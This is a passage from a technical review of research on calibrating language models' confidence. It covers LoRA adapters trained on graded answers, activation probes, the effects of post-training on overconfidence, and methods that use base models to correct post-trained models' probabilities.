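Almost all of this evidence comes from questions that the model answers with a single token. Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to predict the next token of Wikipedia articles. Ordinary LoRA had an ECE of only 0.015 on this task, so there was little overconfidence to correct, and Bayesian-LoRA reduced the ECE to 0.014.

On competition mathematics, Bayesian-LoRA reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5 14B from 0.122 to 0.058, compared with 0.107 for temperature scaling and 0.071 for Laplace-LoRA. But these figures appear to measure calibration over the tokens of the written solution. A model can be well calibrated when predicting those tokens and still be overconfident that its final answer is right.

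Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring confidence in whole answers. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer TriviaQA questions in free form, using several random versions of each adapter, and took the share of matching answers as the confidence. DALorRA had an ECE of 0.052 and BLoB had an ECE of 0.045, both with an AUROC of 0.82. The comparison doesn't include ordinary LoRA, which also gives varied answers when the model samples its tokens at random, so confidence measured from those answers might have been just as well calibrated.

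Another obstacle for UQ4CT is that its penalty requires judging whether each training response is correct. Niu and colleagues note that ordinary chat has no clear measure of correctness, and that matching a reference text token by token is a poor substitute.

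## Can LoRA teach a model to report its confidence?

A LoRA adapter can teach a model to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones if its training data label which of the model's own answers were right. About a thousand graded answers are enough to do better than prompting alone. The resulting confidence often depends more on how hard the question is than on whether the particular answer is right. Some methods also make the model's answers less accurate.

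### Training on the model's own mistakes

An adapter for confidence learns from the model's own answers and whether they were correct. If the model answers "Sydney" when asked "What is the capital of Australia?", the training example consists of the question, that answer and the label "wrong". Most of the adapters discussed so far learn a task instead, so they would learn to answer "Canberra".

Fine-tuning on a task creates an incentive for ever higher confidence. Training on graded answers weakens that incentive because some of the answers are wrong however long training lasts, and high confidence in a wrong answer raises the loss. The adapter can still overfit by memorising which answers were wrong, but it can't lower the loss by becoming more confident in every answer.

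Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced this approach in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022). They fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. The target confidence for each question was GPT-3's average accuracy on that type of question. If GPT-3 got 30% of one kind of multiplication question right, the target was 30% for every question of that kind, whether the numbers were easy or hard.

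### A thousand graded answers

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to train models to predict whether each answer was right. They tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat version of each. The models answered about 20,000 questions from existing benchmarks, and the researchers graded the answers.

Multiple-choice answers were simple to grade. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the free-form answers by comparing each one with a reference answer. On five MMLU subjects, its estimate of a model's accuracy differed from that of human graders by an average of 8.7 percentage points. The difference was 4.5 points for GPT-4, which cost more, and 16.8 points for a simple search for the reference text. GPT-3.5 graded both the training and the test answers, so an adapter's confidence could match those grades and still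 be several points off when measured against human grades.

Kapoor and colleagues compared three ways of learning from the grades:

- The probe was a small neural network that read the model's last-layer activations after the model had processed the question and answer. The model's own weights stayed frozen.
- The LoRA version added an adapter, so training could also change the activations.
- LoRA with a prompt asked whether the answer was correct and trained the adapter to predict one of two tokens, meaning "no" and "yes". The probability of "yes" served as the confidence.

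On multiple-choice MMLU questions, the probe alone beat methods that needed no training. On free-form versions of the same questions, good results required both LoRA and the prompt. Sampled confidence was well calibrated but had weak discrimination. Verbalised confidence ranked answers about as well as the weaker trained methods but was poorly calibrated. ECE was measured after temperature scaling, so the gains in discrimination are clearer evidence that the training helped than the gains in calibration are.

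Kapoor and colleagues also had to add a penalty for changing the model's original token probabilities when training the adapters. Average ECE was 0.299 without the penalty and 0.108 with it, while AUROC rose only from 0.702 to 0.716. Training on graded answers can therefore also produce badly calibrated confidence, even at rank 8.

The team also varied the number of graded answers from 200 to 20,000. About 1,000 were enough to beat the untrained methods and were almost as useful as 20,000. Adding more answers helped less after about 5,000.

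The trained confidence carried over to new material fairly well. The training data contained almost no social science, yet the adapters did about as well on MMLU's social science subjects as on others. Moving from multiple-choice training to free-form testing was harder than the reverse, but LoRA with a prompt, trained on multiple-choice questions, still did better on free-form questions than a probe trained on free-form answers. The adapters also gave lower confidence than prompting did on questions with no known answer.

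In this design, the original model writes the answer, and the software turns on the adapter only to judge that answer. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't change the answers, but the software has to switch between two sets of weights.

In a preliminary study of whether people use such confidence scores, 181 participants took a multiple-choice exam with suggestions from Mistral 7B. They followed confident suggestions more often when the trained adapter produced the scores, and they mostly ignored random scores. Seeing the scores helped the weakest participants most and had less effect on average accuracy.

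### Judging the question or the answer

An adapter could predict errors by learning which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, or by learning to check whether an answer fits its question. To separate these, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect options but kept the original grades, so that only the questions could help predict the grades. The resulting adapter did about as well as the probe, but much worse than an adapter trained on the real answers. Recognising difficult questions therefore explains only part of the result.

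Models can also learn to judge each other's answers. Mistral 7B was better than Llama 2 7B at ranking Llama 2 7B's answers by how likely they were to be correct. Even a classifier that used general-purpose sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, was competitive with the probe. A model therefore doesn't need access to its own internal state to learn useful confidence scores.

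Mistral 7B is the stronger model and may know more of the answers, so this result doesn't show that models lack special information about themselves. A fairer test would compare judges with equal knowledge. The result is useful either way, because a developer with graded answers can train an open model to score the answers of a commercial model whose weights are unavailable.

### Training the stated percentage

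Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, trained the percentage that a model writes after its answer. Let qᵢ be the probability that the model writes the number i on a scale from 0 to N, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The loss is

Σᵢ qᵢ · (y − i / N)²

As with the ordinary Brier score, the model gets the lowest average loss by reporting the true chance that its answer is right. Here it does this by putting all its probability on the closest available number. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average loss is 0.21 when the model writes 70% and about 0.27 when it writes 95%. The method requires one graded answer per question but no estimate of the right confidence. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with the same reward as RLCR in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, and reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 with almost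 no change in accuracy.

Li and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions usually require several steps of reasoning. Training took four minutes on four GPUs. An earlier method, SaySelf, used 100 samples for each of 90,000 questions. The table shows averages over HotpotQA and four other question sets.

| | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
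|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

On HotpotQA itself, the Llama model's ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041, but the Qwen model's fell only from 0.631 to 0.421. The formula shows which confidence has the lowest loss, but training may not reach it.

The choice of training questions also affected calibration. When Li and colleagues trained the Llama model on GSM8K instead, its ECE fell from 0.128 to 0.075 on GSM8K but rose from 0.041 to 0.231 on HotpotQA.

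Unlike the separate judge, this adapter stays on while the model writes its answer, so it can also change the answer. The Llama model's accuracy fell on all five question sets, by 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points. Ministral lost 5.7 points on StrategyQA, a set of questions with unstated reasoning steps, but gained 5.4 on TruthfulQA.

Much of the useful information was available before the model wrote its answer. When the adapted Llama model had to state its confidence before answering, its average AUROC fell only from 0.674 to 0.643, though its ECE worsened more, from 0.108 to 0.177. The AUROC result fits the earlier evidence that adapters partly learn to recognise difficult questions, although a model may also anticipate its answer before writing it.

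Li and colleagues also trained the Llama model to judge GPT-4o's answers. Llama's confidence had an average ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. A small open model can thus improve on a larger model's self-assessment, but with an AUROC of 0.628 it still misses many errors.

### A controlled experiment on Gemma 3 4B

Gains like these could come partly from learning a new response format. Cacioli (2026) included a control for this in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. Cacioli pre-registered the study, committing to the method and success criteria before collecting the results.

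The instruct version of Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its TriviaQA answers, although only 57.2% of them were right. To create training targets, Cacioli sampled ten replies to each of 2,000 other TriviaQA questions and counted how many were correct. Ten correct replies gave a target of 95%, none gave 5%, and other counts gave values in between. Cacioli then trained a rank-16 adapter to produce the model's most common answer followed by the target confidence.

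The original plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. This removed 893 of the 2,000 questions, including all 729 with no correct replies. Of the 1,107 that remained, 963 had a target confidence of 95%, so the adapter could do well in training by writing 95% almost every time. On new questions, its AUROC was lower than the original model's, and the experiment failed by its pre-registered criteria.

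Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. This second version was exploratory because Cacioli decided to run it after the first result.

| | Original model | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 |
| Accuracy | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| Answers with near-maximum confidence | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% |

For the control, Cacioli shuffled the targets among the questions and trained another adapter with the same settings. Its AUROC was 0.501, no better than guessing. The improvement therefore depended on matching the targets to the questions, not just on learning to write a mixture of high and low percentages. The paper gives an interval of 0.132 to 0.203 for the improvement over the original model, but the two scores in the table differ by 0.220, which is outside that interval. So the exact gain is unclear, but it is large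 by either figure.

The adapter sorted answers into two groups. It assigned 5% confidence to 494 answers, of which 22.3% were right, and 95% to 498 answers, of which 77.1% were right. These figures imply an ECE of about 0.18. Replacing 5% with 22% and 95% with 77% would remove almost all of that error on these questions without changing the AUROC. The adapter probably learned to avoid intermediate values from its training targets, since 85% of the questions had either ten correct replies or none.

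Accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points in the version without the filter and by 7.6 points in the filtered version, which contained no wrong answers. Training on wrong answers is therefore an unlikely cause of the drop. Something common to both versions, such as the learning rate or the short answer format, is more likely.

Cacioli compares the adapter with the ten-sample score, which had an AUROC of 0.999, and concludes that training preserved about three quarters of that score's discrimination. But the score counts correct replies, so computing it requires the answer key. Sampled confidence, which only counts how often replies agree, might not come close to 0.999. A fairer comparison is with the entropy of the original model's first token, which needs no answer key and had an AUROC of 0.701.

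Cacioli also reports that accuracy on 498 MMLU questions rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, although the adapter was trained only on trivia. This would bring a 4-billion-parameter model close to the 79% that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured for the instruct version of Llama 3.1 70B. The output format also changed, from "Answer: C" to a lowercase letter followed by the option's text, and Cacioli used a different program to read each format. The program for the new format could read 470 of the adapted model's answers. Counting the other 28 as wrong would still leave accuracy at 73%, so missing answers alone don't explain the gain.

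The program could read only 66 of the shuffled control's 498 answers, so the reported accuracy of 56.1% may not represent the rest. Until someone repeats the test with the same answer format throughout, the MMLU result is weak evidence that confidence training improves answers.

### Targets from an internal probe

A follow-up, *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (Cacioli, 2026), takes its confidence targets from a probe instead of repeated sampling. The probe gives a continuous range of targets, which a LoRA adapter learns to state.

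On seven of the eight models tested, which had 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, the probes had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.88, while average stated confidence was about 95% to 99%. In models with up to 32 billion parameters, the adapters' discrimination was 91% to 115% of the probe's. Averaged over six training runs per model, AUROC was 0.836 for Llama 8B, 0.801 for Qwen 7B and 0.771 for Mistral 7B.

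The method worked less well at 70 billion parameters. A two-stage version closed 66% of the gap, measured from the probabilities of the possible confidence tokens rather than the number the model wrote. Good calibration also required Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset to the confidence scores using labelled answers. ECE was 0.042 after this step.

*Making LLMs Say What They Know* attributes the original overconfidence to the model not using its internal information when it states a confidence number. To test this, Cacioli used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. Patching at the position where the model states its confidence transferred about 90% of the effect in either direction and left 83% of answers unchanged. Patching in the middle of the question had no such effect. These results support the explanation but don't identify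 which parts of the network are responsible.

Other evidence suggests that some of this ability exists before the extra training. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, the stated confidence of the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B already tracked the uncertainty in its direct answers better than chance, and the match improved after instruction tuning and LoRA fine-tuning. That test compares two forms of confidence with each other, so both could still fail to match the model's accuracy.

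The choice of training target mattered a lot in the earlier experiment by Xi and colleagues, which trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. On unfamiliar question sets, the model trained on probe scores did better, with an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.783, than the model trained on the observed share of right answers, with an ECE of 0.227 and an AUROC of 0.747. This was despite the observed share being the more accurate estimate of how often the model answered each training question correctly.

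They attribute this to probe scores being easier to learn than observed accuracy. A probe computes its score from the model's activations, so the same information is available when the model is given a new question. Some of the variation in observed accuracy is not reflected in the activations, so the model can only memorise it.

In the same comparison, ConfTuner had a slightly higher ECE of 0.125 but a better AUROC of 0.815. It trains only the final confidence number, but some responses also include one in the reasoning. In 28% of those responses, the two numbers differed by more than 20 percentage points, compared with 0.1% for the probe-based method, which rewrites both numbers in the training data.

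The probe mainly identified which questions the model could answer. Its AUROC averaged 0.85 over four question sets, but only 0.65 when Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question. Averaging the probe's scores over all the answers to a question, which discards the differences between them, gave better training targets and lowered ECE to 0.099.

None of these targets solved the problem of consistent errors. Xi and colleagues asked MMLU questions with the options in four orders and picked out those where the model chose the same wrong answer every time. Average confidence in these answers stayed between 0.65 and 0.89 with every method they tested, including the probe itself.

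## Do calibration gains reflect better knowledge or better reporting?

Most calibration gains from fine-tuning seem to reflect better reporting. The model's answers change fairly little, and its confidence moves closer to how often they are right. Probes of a model's internal activations can often separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own confidence does, and post-training leaves much of this signal in place. But some fine-tuning also changes which questions a model can answer, so a lower ECE alone doesn't show whether knowledge or reporting improved.

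### What each explanation predicts

A fall in ECE has three possible sources, which have different effects on the other measures.

| | Accuracy on new questions | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better knowledge | rises | can rise or fall | falls if the model was overconfident |
| Better discrimination | unchanged | rises | can rise or fall |
| Better reporting | unchanged | unchanged | falls |

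A test of knowledge has to use facts that were not in the fine-tuning data and keep the answer format fixed, because a model can also gain accuracy by learning the format.

A rise in AUROC, which means that a model's stated confidence ranks its answers better after training, is harder to interpret. The model may have learned to detect errors it couldn't detect before, or it may have started to report a difference that its activations already contained. A probe on the original model can help distinguish these cases. If the probe already ranked answers as well as the trained model's stated confidence does, the training mainly improved reporting. Cacioli's adapters fit this case, since their stated confidence ranked answers nearly as well as probes on the original models did. An earlier control with shuffled targets had also shown that learning a new response format was not enough to produce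 the improvement.

### Probes before and after post-training

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang and colleagues trained probes on Mistral 7B to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They used only answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95, which anyone relying on the model's confidence would have accepted. The table shows the probes' AUROC at four of the model's 32 layers.

| | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 |
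|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.739 | 0.753 | 0.781 | 0.809 |
| After ten epochs of DPO | 0.735 | 0.774 | 0.786 | 0.804 |

DPO raised the model's ECE to 0.410 and lowered its accuracy but hardly changed the internal signal. We would expect this if DPO mainly damaged reporting, although the lower accuracy shows that the answers got worse too.

The paper leaves unclear which models it compared. It describes a set of 2,000 confident errors, but the pre-trained Mistral model made only 97 and the instruct model from which DPO began made 1,615, so some of the answers must have come from another model. The paper also labels the first row "base", which elsewhere means that instruct model, so the comparison may not include the pre-trained model.

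The same paper reports a much larger fall in AUROC for agreement between samples, from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in instruct models, but it is unclear which questions these figures cover. The 0.51 probably comes from confident answers, because a separate test limited to such answers gave similar AUROCs for sample agreement: 0.535 for the instruct version of Mistral 7B and 0.516 for Qwen3 8B. Samples tend to agree on confident answers whether they are right or wrong, so the fall doesn't show that sampled confidence stops working on questions in general. Even among the confident answers, the entropy of the model's final token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.686 for Mistral and 0.732 for Qwen.

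Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned and fully post-trained versions. They gave each model simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and averaged its activations separately for the true and false statements. They used the difference between the two averages, which is a direction in the model's activation space, as a probe for whether a new statement was true.

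The directions in the base, instruction-tuned and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B were very similar. When a probe built from the base model's activations was used on the other two versions, its accuracy was within four percentage points of that of each version's own probe on all six test sets. For example, it classified 95.9% of statements about cities correctly in the instruct model, compared with 94.7% for the instruct model's own probe. Adding the base model's direction to the instruct model's activations changed the instruct model's answers from "false" to "true" about as well as adding its own direction.

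Du and colleagues looked for where models store facts by copying activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one and checking which positions changed the answer. The positions were nearly the same before and after post-training. Copying activations from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training therefore kept the old representations of facts and added new ones, so it does more than change how a model reports what it knows.

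They also tested whether post-training causes overconfidence by altering entropy neurons, which are neurons in the last layer that scale all the logits up or down without changing their order, much as a temperature does. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons with similar properties, so the overconfidence must have another cause. All these experiments used short, unambiguous statements, and a model may represent the truth of its own answers to hard questions differently.

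### Probes compared with stated confidence

The clearest case of better reporting comes from forecasting. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari et al., 2026) studied a version of Qwen3 8B trained with reinforcement learning to predict events from news articles. Over 3,020 forecasts, the model's stated probability had an ECE of 0.093, and a probe on its activations had an ECE of 0.044. Their AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.758 and 0.756, so the probe was better calibrated but no better at telling good forecasts from bad ones. When the model stated a confidence of about 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and at 0.75 it was right 44% of the time.

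A probe learns from labelled outcomes, so part of its advantage in ECE comes from those labels rather than from the activations. A simple correction fitted to the stated probabilities might have achieved the same result.

In two other models, the probes also ranked forecasts better than stated confidence did. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe had an AUROC of 0.783 and an ECE of 0.102, compared with 0.691 and 0.255 for stated confidence. For the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, AUROC was 0.768 for the probe and 0.669 for stated confidence. Some responses included their answer or probability in the reasoning, where the probe could detect it. After Sarfati and colleagues removed these responses, the probe's advantage in AUROC was clear only for GLM-4.5-Air.

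They also tested training that targets confidence directly, using the reinforcement learning method of Ma and colleagues, which rewards accuracy and calibration separately. On competition mathematics, a probe on Qwen3 8B had an AUROC of 0.894 before this training, and the best other measure, based on token probabilities, had 0.752. After training, the figures were 0.929 and 0.865. The gap shrank by more than half, which suggests that the model's outputs came to express more of the information in its activations. However, the prompts differed before and after training, and the probe's AUROC also rose, so better reporting may not fully explain the change.

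*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) found a similar gap in five instruct models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On factual and logical questions, probes had an ECE 0.17 to 0.20 lower than stated confidence and an AUROC 0.09 to 0.15 higher. The gains were smaller on mathematics.

### Detecting an error is not knowing the answer

A probe that detects a wrong answer doesn't show that the model has the right one. To test whether it does, Huang and colleagues took 500 confident errors from each of two instruct models and checked how highly the model had ranked the first token of the correct answer.

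On TriviaQA, the correct token's median rank was 6 for Mistral 7B and 5 for the Qwen model. On PopQA, which has more obscure questions, the median ranks were 42 and 16. Even a high rank didn't imply much probability. The correct token's logit was on average about 10 below that of the wrong token the model chose, and a gap that large makes a token less than a ten-thousandth as likely. In these cases, better reporting could have warned the user about the error but could not have supplied the answer.

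This sample is deliberately extreme because it includes only errors made with at least 0.95 confidence. When a model is less certain, the right answer may often be a close second.

### Why stated confidence differs from the internal signal

One explanation is that a model computes its chance of being right separately from its stated confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained two linear probes on the activations of the base Qwen2.5 7B model. The first predicted how many of 50 sampled answers to a question would be right, and the second predicted the confidence the model would state if asked.

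Both probes worked, but the directions they used were almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. If stated confidence depends on one direction and the accuracy signal lies along another, the model can internally represent a question as hard without stating lower confidence.

This result is weaker than it sounds because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. When Miao and Ungar compared sets of ten directions for each probe, the average angle was between 76 and 80 degrees, compared with 79 for random sets. The angles therefore show no sign of a special connection between the two signals or of a mechanism that keeps them apart. Perpendicular directions can also carry related information if activations along them tend to vary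 together.

Miao and Ungar also report that the directions for high confidence and high accuracy became partly opposed when the prompt asked the model both to solve a problem and to rate its confidence. The cosine similarity between them reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 when it also solved the problem. Miao and Ungar attribute this to reasoning interfering with self-assessment, but the wording of the task seems a more likely cause. The combined prompt asked for the confidence first, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had done any reasoning.

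A second experiment gives stronger evidence that stated confidence can be changed on its own. Miao and Ungar built a vector from the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence activations for the same questions. Adding the vector raised stated confidence, and subtracting the vector lowered it. They used the accuracy probe to choose how much to add for each question. On competition mathematics, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5 7B. The models produced their answers in a separate run without the vector, so this improvement can only have come from reporting.

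These appear to be base models, so stated confidence can differ from the internal signal even before post-training. Vectors from base models also changed stated confidence in instruct models. In the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest subtraction of the vector lowered average stated confidence from 88% to 11%. The direction that controls stated confidence therefore survives post-training. The probe comparisons across training stages are better evidence of whether the accuracy signal also survives.

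### The base model as a reference

If post-training mainly inflates confidence, the base model's confidence should help correct it. Several methods use it to do so without labelled answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the earliest, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA). DACA fits a single temperature that brings the post-trained model's option probabilities as close as possible to the base model's, using only questions on which both models choose the same answer.

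Questions on which the base and post-trained models disagree would distort the fit, because the base model's confidence refers to a different answer. Suppose the models disagree on 30% of questions, and on those the base model is right 30% of the time and the post-trained model 50% of the time. If the base model is calibrated on those questions, its average confidence there is 30%. A post-trained model that copied this confidence would be underconfident by 20 percentage points on them, which would add 0.06 to its overall ECE.

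Disagreements between the models also push the temperature too high. Suppose the base model gives two options 40% and 60%, while the post-trained model gives them 90% and 10%. No temperature can make the post-trained model prefer the second option. Raising the temperature only moves its probability for the first option closer to 50%, so the best match to the base model's 40% is approached as the temperature goes to infinity. Luo and colleagues state a similar result for any number of options. With more than two, it doesn't always hold, because an extreme temperature also raises the probability of options that both models reject, but disagreements still often push the temperature up.

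DACA worked about as well as temperature scaling with labels. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, it reduced the average ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.097 using a small labelled set for each subject.

The successive Tulu 3 models provide more evidence about what post-training changes. The table shows their ECE and Brier scores on medical exam questions.

| | ECE before DACA | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
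|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| Instruction tuning and DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| Instruction tuning, DPO and RLVR | 0.252 | 0.060 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

DPO raised both ECE and the Brier score considerably. After a single temperature corrected the overall level of confidence, all three models had almost the same Brier score. That score also depends on accuracy and discrimination, so unless changes in those two canceled out, DPO and RLVR barely affected either on these questions. They mostly raised the models' expressed confidence and left their knowledge about the same.

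DACA also reduced GPT-4o's ECE on the medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070 with Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model from a different company, as the reference. The method therefore needs only a reasonably calibrated reference model that often gives the same answers as the post-trained model. It doesn't depend on recovering something the post-trained model inherited from its own base version.

### Learning from disagreements

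Leaving out disagreements wastes a lot of data. *SupportCal* found that, across a pool of models, a base model and its post-trained version disagreed on a median of 28.9% of medical questions and 46.7% of mathematics questions. When *SupportCal* gradually put the disagreements back into the temperature fit, ECE first fell, was lowest with roughly half of them included, and then rose. With a separate weight for each disagreement, ECE kept falling until all of them were included, so some disagreements are evidently informative.

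*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines where in the network disagreements between the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B arise. For every layer, the researchers computed the probabilities each model would give the options if it answered from that layer. When the two models agreed on the answer, their probabilities were similar through most of the network, but the instruct model ended up more confident. When they disagreed, their probabilities diverged sharply at one of the middle layers.

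Their method, now called DiCal, matches the final probabilities for agreements, as DACA does. For disagreements, it matches how steadily the preferred answer gains support in the layers after the split. The size of the split determines the weight of each part for a given question. The table shows ECE on MMLU.

| | Uncorrected | DACA | DiCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 |
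| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 |

Temperature scaling with labelled answers reached an error of 0.015 for the Llama model and 0.023 for the Qwen model. DiCal also produces only a single temperature, which it chooses using information about layers. This temperature removes most of the error, which is good evidence that much of the overconfidence is a fairly uniform distortion of the probabilities.

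### Recovering the base model's confidence

BaseCal, the method of Tan and colleagues, uses the base model to score each answer that the instruct model writes. As described earlier, this greatly reduced ECE on TriviaQA. It also lowered the Brier score for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.209 to 0.172, but a temperature fitted to labelled answers did about as well, at 0.170. The two methods were also close for Olmo 2 7B (0.195 with BaseCal and 0.194 with the fitted temperature) and Qwen2.5 7B (0.179 and 0.185). The base model's probabilities therefore corrected the level of confidence but added little information about which answers were right.

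A second version of BaseCal estimates the base model's confidence in an answer without running the base model. Tan and colleagues trained a linear map from the instruct model's last hidden state to the base model's, then fed the result into the base model's output layer. On TriviaQA, this gave an ECE of 0.039 for Llama, close to the 0.031 from running the base model. The ECE was 0.031 for Olmo and 0.139 for Qwen. The instruct model's last hidden state therefore still contained enough information to reconstruct most of the base model's confidence. However, the map learns from examples of the base model's states, so it may supply some of that information itself.

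Base models are not always a good reference. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tried the approach on five Qwen3 reasoning models and found that the base model's confidence did worse than sampled confidence for every model and dataset. One possible reason is that a reasoning model reaches many of its answers through long chains of thought that its base version would rarely produce, so the base model's probability is a poor indicator of whether the reasoning was sound.

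### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

A probe may detect how hard a question is rather than whether a particular answer is right. Difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. Model B in the earlier example only sorted questions into an easy half and a hard half, yet its AUROC was 0.81, about as high as that of the best probe in the DPO comparison.

The most direct test compares right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. As described earlier, Xi and colleagues' probe did much worse on this test, but still better than chance.

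Other results support the same conclusion. Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe reads only the prompt, before the model has written anything. In the forecasting study, probes at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.76, the same as the probe that read the reasoning. The forecasts were at least 86% accurate when the news articles in the prompt mentioned the correct answer and at most 33% accurate when they didn't, so a probe could do well by detecting whether the articles were helpful. Kapoor and colleagues also found that one model can learn to judge another's answers without access to the other model's internal state.

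But an early signal may reflect an answer the model has already reached rather than the difficulty of the question. When Sarfati and colleagues forced a 32-billion-parameter version of the forecasting model to answer without reasoning, on 67% of the questions it gave the same answer that it most often gave with reasoning.

Kale compared probes before and after the model wrote its answer, and the later probes had lower calibration error in most layers. On mathematics, the probes' AUROC was roughly 0.64 before the answer and 0.69 after it, calculated by adding the reported gains to the AUROC of stated confidence. The answer therefore adds some information, but a predictor that read only the question could learn to reproduce much of the later probes' advantage in calibration.

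A good estimate of a question's difficulty may be enough to decide whether to pass it to an expert, but it doesn't help in choosing between two conflicting answers to that question.

### When reporting is not the whole story

Better reporting can't repair a model's ranking of answers by confidence if training has destroyed it. Temperature scaling can't change this ranking when each question has two options, but it sometimes can when there are more. Suppose a model gives 0.69 and 0.31 to the only two plausible options on one question. On another, it gives 0.82 to one option and 0.06 to each of three others. At T = 2, the top confidences become 0.60 and 0.55, which reverses their order. Such changes depend on how the remaining probability is spread, and they don't necessarily rank right answers higher.

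Discrimination can worsen while ECE improves, as happened after DPO in *Know When You're Wrong*. Someone who looked only at ECE would have concluded that the model's confidence had become more useful.

Fine-tuning can also change the answers themselves. The disagreement rates in *SupportCal* mean that post-training often changes a model's preferred answer on more than a quarter of the questions. Cacioli's adapter trained without the filter ranked its answers better but got fewer right. Xiao and colleagues' second method raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, which is too much to be just a change in reporting.

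The supervised fine-tuning in *Know When You're Wrong* improved accuracy, AUROC and ECE. If the model's average confidence had stayed the same, the extra right answers would have accounted for at most 0.038 of the 0.129 fall in ECE. The rest required a change in confidence, and the higher AUROC shows that the model did more than lower its confidence uniformly. The model was tested on the tasks it had trained on, so its higher accuracy may reflect practice more than new knowledge.
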